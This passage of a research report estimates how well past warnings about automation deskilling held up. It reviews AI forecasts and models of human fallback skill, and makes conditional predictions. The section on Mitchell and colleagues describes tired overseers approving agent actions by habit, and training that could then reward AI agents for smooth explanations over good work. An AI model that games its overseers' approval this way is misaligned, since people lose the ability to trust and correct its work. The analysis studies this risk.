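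But failure alone doesn't create a need for the old skill, as the phone list and the broken power loom show. The need can also arise without any failure, as it did for the Finnish accountants.

Another feature, whether the people affected are doing a job, fits the scores better. All six supported need claims concern workers such as pilots, doctors and accountants, while all four mixed ones mainly concern pupils or the general public. Someone at work often has to produce a correct result on time, but a lost driver can usually stop and ask. This pattern became apparent only after the table was finished, and some scores were based partly on professional responsibility, so the pattern needs testing on new cases.

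### Crowston and Bolici's model

Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, try to predict which uses of AI reduce the need for skill. They break the work into steps: a person assesses the task, gives the system an input, judges the output, accepts or edits it, and completes the task. If the input comes ready-made, and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, an expert has no chance to do better than a novice. They call this levelling and count it as deskilling. Experience remains valuable if judging or editing the output takes expertise.

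They compare this model with 11 sets of results from earlier research and classify six as deskilling, four as maintaining skill and one as upskilling. In one of the six, 50 non-programmers built a web page with an AI model, and 95 per cent of them finished in about the same time as professionals. In one of the four, software proposed billing codes for medical records, and experienced staff gained most because they could reject wrong codes faster. The freedom to write one's own prompts mattered less than the model suggested, as both sets of results in which people could prompt more freely still showed levelling.

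The accounting software fits the model well, since it did the calculations itself and its users rarely checked them. Calculators fit less well. Their answers need no editing, so the model would predict deskilling, but pupils kept learning arithmetic in lessons. The model leaves out the practice people get when they aren't using the tool.

It also uses deskilling to mean a fall in the skill a job requires. Crowston and Bolici put the customer-support assistant in this category because it helped novices most. Yet the agents worked faster during outages, which suggests that they gained ability even as the job required less skill.

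Less reliable tools are not always more dangerous. Recruiters who assessed job applications with a less accurate AI system checked more carefully for themselves and ended up more accurate than those with a better system. Frequent mistakes can keep people in practice, so the riskier tool may be one that fails too rarely to keep anyone alert but often enough that someone still needs the skill, as Bainbridge suspected.

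### How little 13 cases can prove

A simple calculation shows how uncertain the overall record is. Let *p* be the true share of loss warnings that would earn a supported score. Under a uniform prior, every value of *p* from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at the start. If *k* of *n* tested warnings succeed, each value of *p* is then weighted by how likely it makes that record, which is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). The average of *p* under these weights is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the success rate the record would show with one extra success and one extra failure.

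With two successes in 13 cases, the estimated chance that a loss warning is right is 3/15, or 20 per cent. The central 95 per cent interval is wide, running from 5 to 43 per cent, and other reasonable choices change the estimate a good deal.

| How the cases are counted | *k* | *n* | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only supported scores are successes | 2 | 13 | 20% | 5% to 43% |
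| Mixed scores are successes too | 11 | 13 | 80% | 57% to 95% |
| Autopilots are a single, mixed case | 1 | 12 | 14% | 2% to 36% |
| Ten forgotten warnings are added, all wrong | 2 | 23 | 12% | 3% to 27% |
| Ten forgotten warnings are added, all right | 12 | 23 | 52% | 33% to 71% |

The share of loss warnings that hold up depends most on how mixed scores are counted. Across the 13 cases, about one warning in five holds up if mixed scores count as misses, while four in five contain some truth if mixed scores are included. A sceptic and a critic of automation can therefore both cite the same cases honestly.

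The last two rows show how selective memory could distort the record. Protzko and Schooler remark that old complaints about technology are "entertaining to review", which gives people a reason to collect the silly ones. Accident investigators and worried professionals have more reason to remember the warnings that came true. Nobody knows how many warnings of either kind have been forgotten.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the cases as independent draws from one population. Several rows concern the same technology, and Thamus's warning and a colonoscopy society's warning may not belong to the same population. Cohen similarly complained that in panics, people build a theory on too few cases and then apply it to too many.

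### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The calculation also assumes a warning doesn't affect the outcome, but people who believe a warning may act on it. Garland notes that a moral panic can stop the behaviour it condemns, amplify it or change it into something else. A warning about skill can have similar effects.

An accurate warning can look wrong afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the loss. Suppose critics issue 20 warnings, and ten of them would come true if nobody reacted. People act on eight of those ten and prevent the loss in six. Only four losses then occur, so the critics appear to have been right 20 per cent of the time instead of 50.

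The claim that a warning prevented the loss it predicted could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence of its own. People must have changed what they did because of the warning, and the loss should be greater where nobody did. There is some evidence that people responded to warnings about calculators, but nobody has compared the loss of skill where they did and where they didn't. Autopilots don't need this explanation, because the 747 pilots did not practise navigating without the computer and the predicted weakness appeared.

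Predicting that a skill will become obsolete can also cause people to lose it, as happened when the US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation. Crowston and Bolici think employers may be similarly tempted to cut back on training because their staff do well enough with AI. If so, confident predictions that a skill is obsolete may contribute more to its loss than the tool itself.

Critics can make their warnings easier to judge by stating what would prevent the loss, as Adam Smith did with schooling. A country that provided no schools and saw no decline would count against his warning.

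## Forecasting loss of human ability under advanced AI

Few forecasts about advanced AI state their conditions as clearly as Adam Smith did. Several focus less on the loss of skill than on its possible consequences, such as dependence on machines or loss of control over them.

### What the forecasters expect

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned of "enfeeblement". They imagined organisations handing more and more work to AI to keep up with competitors, until people have little reason to learn anything and displaced workers struggle to return.

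*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI takes over that role, people could lose their influence, perhaps permanently. This could happen even if people kept all their skills. Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) deals more directly with loss of ability. Krook expects that once AI outcompetes people, relying on human judgement will stop making sense, and people will gradually lose skills such as critical thinking, decision-making and caring for others.

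The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by researchers from 30 countries, is more cautious. According to *Skill decay* (Dunham, 2026), it describes emerging evidence that routinely delegating mental work to AI may harm critical thinking and memory. The studies it cites include the Polish colonoscopy study, which is weak evidence about either ability.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the most specific forecast. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps and often ask their users to approve their actions. Mitchell and colleagues expect that approving these actions will wear down the abilities it requires. Users get more requests than they can examine, so they start approving by habit, and they no longer do the work that taught them to recognize mistakes. Developers may then train agents on those approvals. If tired users approve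 anything that reads smoothly, training could reward smooth explanations instead of good work.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared in September 2026 that AI companies were harming the subject by treating its famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said the real goal was understanding. Peter Scholze had made a similar point about an earlier declaration, saying that mathematics "can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians" (quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*).

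| Forecast | Main claims | How testable it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enfeeblement | Disuse, loss and need | Poorly: it names no skill, group or date |
| Gradual disempowerment | Net harm, through lost influence | Not by skills tests, since people could lose influence without losing skill |
| Krook | Disuse and loss | Partly: researchers can test decision-making, but the forecast has no date |
| International AI Safety Report | Loss | Partly: it names critical thinking and memory, but almost any result would fit "may" |
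| Mitchell and colleagues | Disuse, loss and need | Fairly well: employers can plant errors in an agent's work and count how many people catch |
| Fields medallists | Net harm | Poorly: mathematicians have no agreed measure of how well they understand their subject |

The forecast about overseers looks the strongest by the markers of past accuracy. It concerns people at work who must step in when a machine goes wrong, and the evidence supported the need claim in all six earlier cases of that kind. It is less certain that those people will lose skill. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about tiredness and automation bias, not lost skill. They also rely on the brain-activity study of essay writers, which didn't show a lasting effect. Enfeeblement and Krook's forecast are about the mind in general, and no past warning that broad has been scored as supported on loss.

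### Surveys and expert opinion

In June 2026 Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, surveyed more than 70 senior leaders. Half said that critical skills were already eroding in their organisations, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). Only one company in ten had a plan to address this, and one in three had never discussed it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the leaders expected deskilling to become a real threat within three to five years.

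These answers are opinions about skill, not measurements of it. Executives mostly see work that their staff produced with AI. The Finnish accountants' managers noticed nothing wrong for years, and Gillen's pilots believed they could fly manoeuvres but then scored below the licence standard on them. David Martin of Boston Consulting Group suggests that workers go without AI for one week every quarter to prove they can still do their jobs. Employers would learn more from recording how those weeks went than from another survey.

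Specialists can overstate the evidence too. Dunham quotes Adam Green, a neuroscientist who treats satellite navigation as a proven precedent for AI, although nobody has shown that satnavs caused a lasting decline in drivers' abilities. Dunham also quotes Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, an information scientist, who says of lost skills, "I don't think you can redevelop it." Research on retraining suggests otherwise, and the Finnish accountants were recovering their skills within two years. Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on human and machine intelligence, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight", which is likely if nobody tests people before they lose the skill.

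### The case that the loss won't matter

Some forecasters expect people to swap old skills for new ones. The Burning Glass Institute, an American research group that studies the job market, assessed how AI affects 1,000 workplace skills. It concluded that people will need a deeper understanding of the skills AI can automate, so that they can direct and evaluate the AI. In separate research, it found that demand was falling for skills that AI can automate and rising for skills that AI can assist, often within the same job.

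*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining. The report forecasts what employers will want, and it could be right even if workers forget their old skills, because learning one skill doesn't preserve another. Forecasts that people will become worse at evaluating AI matter more if the new work consists of evaluating it.

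A stronger objection is that keeping people as a fallback will become pointless once AI outperforms them. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI alone outperformed the people alone. In such cases, involving a person in every decision may lower quality.

Singh and colleagues clarify this objection by separating an AI system's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). Suppose an AI system gets 90 tasks in 100 right when it functions but is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. Without it, staff who have kept in practice would get 60 in 100 right, and staff who haven't would get 30. The lost skill therefore leads to 1.5 fewer correct tasks in every 100, which is 5 per cent of the 30-task difference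 between the two groups. If the AI improves to 99 tasks in 100 but is unavailable just as often, the loss is still 1.5. If it is unavailable only 0.5 per cent of the time, the loss falls to 0.15.

Greater capability alone therefore doesn't remove the need for a fallback, but greater reliability can. (Even if the average is acceptable, the result can be disastrous if one of the lost tasks is landing an aircraft.) A second AI system might also serve as the fallback, or the organisation might be able to stop work safely until the first system returns. Gan and Gan accept that the necessary human reserve could then be small or zero.

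Neither solution would satisfy Scholze. If the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, people need the skill even when AI never makes a mistake.

### How AI differs from earlier tools

Earlier tools usually replaced one skill at a time. Calculator users still had to read, and drivers with a satnav still had to write their own letters. A single chatbot can now do all of these things, so someone who stops practising one skill may get less incidental practice at related ones. This breadth also makes it harder for displaced workers to find work that still needs people. But it doesn't make any single skill fade faster, and a person who uses AI for many tasks may use it only a little for each.

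AI is also spreading faster. Singh and colleagues report that AI generated about half of Google's new code in late 2025 and about three-quarters in 2026, with engineers approving it. At that pace, programmers can go from writing code to reviewing it before a three-year study ends. This also makes skill loss harder to measure, because researchers need to test people without AI before they become dependent on it. Researchers could still recruit many professionals who learned their jobs without AI, but that will get harder each year.

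Unlike a satnav, a chatbot can teach the skill it replaces. Trials have found small average gains in learning as well as some large losses, so forecasts based on earlier tools that could only do the work may be too pessimistic.

AI can also back up other AI, which an autopilot couldn't do for itself. This works best if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If the second checker misses half of the errors that the first one missed, 5 per cent do. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer's mistakes can also overlap with the AI's, for example if both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

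### Fewer jobs for beginners

Power looms and accounting software also removed work that beginners learned from, but AI may do this in many professions at once. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US on entry to office careers, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that employers created this gap mostly by not hiring, rather than by laying people off.

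In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job adverts in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. The researchers warned that young workers could miss the experience they need to advance, but also that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates had risen and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back.

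The size of the gap depends on the starting point. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the trend from 2015 to 2019 and got about 3 million jobs. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, so the difference isn't a dispute between rival groups. Neither figure measures the effect of AI.

Other evidence suggests that companies are becoming choosier about beginners. *Frozen job ladder*, an analysis by the Canadian bank RBC, finds that American firms have added experienced staff while keeping the number of junior staff flat. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers are changing what they ask for in entry-level roles. But McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes novices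 harder to train. It also cites Yale researchers who found no clear effect of AI across the economy.

Fewer beginners would mean fewer experts later, even if everyone who gets a job learns as much as before. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, and each year 50 retire and 50 beginners complete their training. If employers start hiring 8 per cent fewer beginners, the number of experts will stay at 1,000 until the smaller groups finish training. From then on, only 46 new experts will join each year, and after ten years the profession will still have 960. If employers stopped hiring beginners altogether, it would lose half its experts over the same ten years.

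The remaining beginners may also get less practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm that wants human skill only as a fallback gives the most hands-on work to its least skilled staff, who have the most to learn. If workers can easily leave for jobs that teach them more, the firm may instead give that work to more skilled staff, because extra skill helps them most in the job market. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that firms using AI behave this way.

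### Why better AI can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan's model explains how a sensible organisation could let the skills it falls back on decline. In the model, staff look for errors with help from an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation chooses how much routine work to leave to staff as practice and how much extra training to buy. Both cost money, but skill fades without them.

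The model treats skill and the checker as two sources of evidence that add together. Let *K* be the evidence that trained staff contribute and *C* the evidence from the checker. Untrained people contribute 0.25. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors it catches is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *C*) − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations from its mean. The 1.645 comes from the limit on false alarms. When the checker fails, *C* falls to zero.

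Gan and Gan calculated what the organisation would do with each of three checkers. Each row below describes the organisation after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Checker's evidence (*C*) | Routine work kept as practice | Staff's evidence (*K*) | Errors caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
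| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the total evidence is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73. Its square root is 4.09, and subtracting 1.645 leaves 2.45, which corresponds to catching 99.3 per cent of errors. Without the checker, the total is 0.73, and the same calculation gives 21.5 per cent.

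The organisation stops paying for practice because skill adds little while a good checker is working. If staff start with 0.48 units of evidence, one more unit raises detection by about ten percentage points with the weakest checker but by only 0.2 points with the best. The organisation in this example bears the full cost of its errors, so it isn't being careless or leaving others to pay. With the middle checker, if it bore only 30 per cent of that cost, it would keep even less skill and catch 23 per cent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50 per cent.

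Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation still misses fewer errors with the best checker (8.8 per cent) than with the weakest (15.0 per cent). During failures alone, however, it misses 41.3 per cent with the best checker and 23.0 per cent with the weakest. Autopilots involve the same trade-off. If errors cluster in failures, the long-run average understates the share missed. Gan and Gan note that an attacker would strike at the start of a failure, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5 per cent.

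The organisation could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the best checker, this would raise its costs by about 15 per cent. It could also accept more false alarms during a failure. If false alarms rose from 5 to 20 per cent of sound work, the share of errors caught would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but staff would have to re-examine much more work.

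These percentages depend on numbers that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They assumed that 15 per cent of skill disappears each period, that the checker is not working 20 per cent of the time, and that its failures tend to last. They also assumed the cost of practice, training and missed errors, and how much evidence each checker provides. They don't say whether a period is a week or a year. They assume everyone knows when the checker has failed, and they leave out automation bias.

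The central result needs fewer assumptions. It assumes that skill becomes less useful as the checker improves, which wouldn't be true of a tool that works best when experts use it. It also assumes that skill fades without practice, as laboratory studies suggest.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Retraining after a failure takes time, so the organisation needs enough skill to last until the training works. In a separate example from Gan and Gan, staff need one unit of skill to do the job and lose 10 per cent of their remaining skill each period, while new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who begin with exactly one unit fall short after one period, when they have 0.9 units, and have 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three.

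To have one unit left after three periods of decay, they need a starting reserve *R* for which *R* × 0.9³ = 1, so *R* is 1/0.729, or 1.372 units. On the day the checker fails, they therefore need about 37 per cent more skill than the job requires. If training took 12 periods, they would need 1/0.9¹¹, or about 3.2 units.

Gan and Gan assumed the 10 per cent loss and the four-period delay. At 10 per cent a period, skill halves in about 6.6 periods. In Tatel's pooled studies, people lost half of what training had added to their accuracy in about 6.5 months, so 10 per cent a month is plausible for newly trained people who stop practising completely. Experienced staff may lose skill more slowly. The calculation also assumes that no reinforcements arrive and that staff don't improve by doing the checks themselves during the failure. If they do improve, they can start with less skill.

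An organisation could replace these assumptions with measurements. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise sound work and testing staff at intervals, with and without the checker. They would count false alarms as well as misses, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Such tests need to be large. In their example, 100 flawed and 100 sound items would be enough to tell whether staff were far below a high standard, but too few to detect the skill lost between one test and the next.

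### Five conditional forecasts

The earlier cases provide rough starting probabilities. Among the 13 tested loss claims, the evidence supported two of the five in which people largely stopped practising and none of the other eight. Adding one supported and one unsupported claim to each group, as before, gives a 43 per cent chance of a supported loss where practice largely stops and 10 per cent where it doesn't. These estimates may be somewhat low, because a proper test might have found real losses in some of the cases that scored as mixed.

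The forecasts below adjust these starting points by judgement. Each assumes that its condition holds and that somebody runs a test large enough to detect the stated difference. If nobody runs such a test, the forecast counts as untested rather than wrong. "SD" means standard deviations.

| Group and condition | Test without AI | Predicted result | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced programmers, if AI writes nearly all their code and their employers require no unaided practice | Finding planted errors in unfamiliar code, once in 2027 and again by the end of 2029 | Average score falls by at least 0.3 SD | 45–65% |
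| New programmers, if they may use AI without limits | The same kind of test after two years in the job, by the end of 2030 | At least 0.1 SD below new colleagues randomly assigned to regular work without AI | 50–70% |
| Secondary pupils who may use AI for homework, if schools keep teaching mathematics and setting exams without AI | A mathematics exam after two school years, by mid-2030 | At least 0.2 SD below classes randomly assigned to do the same exercises at school without AI | 15–30% |
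| Experienced endoscopists, if they use AI in at least 80 per cent of examinations | Adenoma detection on randomly chosen days with AI off, by the end of 2030 | At least 3 percentage points below centres randomly assigned to get AI later | 15–30% |
| Adults who use AI every day for writing and planning, if they keep doing so for a year | A standard reasoning test, by the end of 2031 | At least 0.2 SD below similar users randomly assigned to avoid AI for that year | 5–15% |

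The closest precedent for the experienced programmers is the Boeing 747 pilots who navigated poorly without their computers. They too had learned a skill thoroughly and then stopped using it. A fall of 0.3 SD would move the average programmer to about the 38th percentile of the original scores. People in Tatel's studies lost that much accuracy in about four months without practice. But programmers who review AI-written code still get some practice at finding errors, and many will already have lost some skill before a first test in 2027. Both facts make a further fall less likely, so the range extends only moderately above the 43 per cent starting point.

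For new programmers, the best guide is the six trials that compared ways of using the same AI tool. In four of the six, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised their later scores by at least 0.13 SD. Adding one success and one failure to that count gives an estimate of 63 per cent. Two years of missed practice could produce a larger gap than a short trial, but new programmers also have colleagues to learn from and good reasons to understand their code, which could make the gap smaller.

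Calculators are the closest precedent for the pupils, because schools kept teaching arithmetic and trials found no general loss of skill. The evidence supported none of the four past claims of loss in which teaching or practice clearly continued, so the starting estimate is 1/6, or 17 per cent. The range extends above this because a chatbot can do a whole homework exercise, and the Turkish students who practised with an open chatbot did worse in their exam.

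Endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points in Poland but showed no clear decline in Norway or Japan. Endoscopists also get some practice when AI is on. But if they used AI in four-fifths of examinations, they would do much less unaided work than the Polish doctors did, so the range starts above 10 per cent. As in Poland, a fall could reflect reduced effort instead of lost skill.

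The forecast for adults is the nearest testable version of enfeeblement. Its closest precedent is the randomised trial in which learning to use the internet had no effect on older people's cognitive abilities. People who hand their writing and planning to AI still reason at work, in arguments and while shopping, and a year is short compared with the decades that Hendrycks and Krook have in mind. Finding no difference would therefore count against rapid general decline, but it would not rule out an effect on children who grow up with AI.
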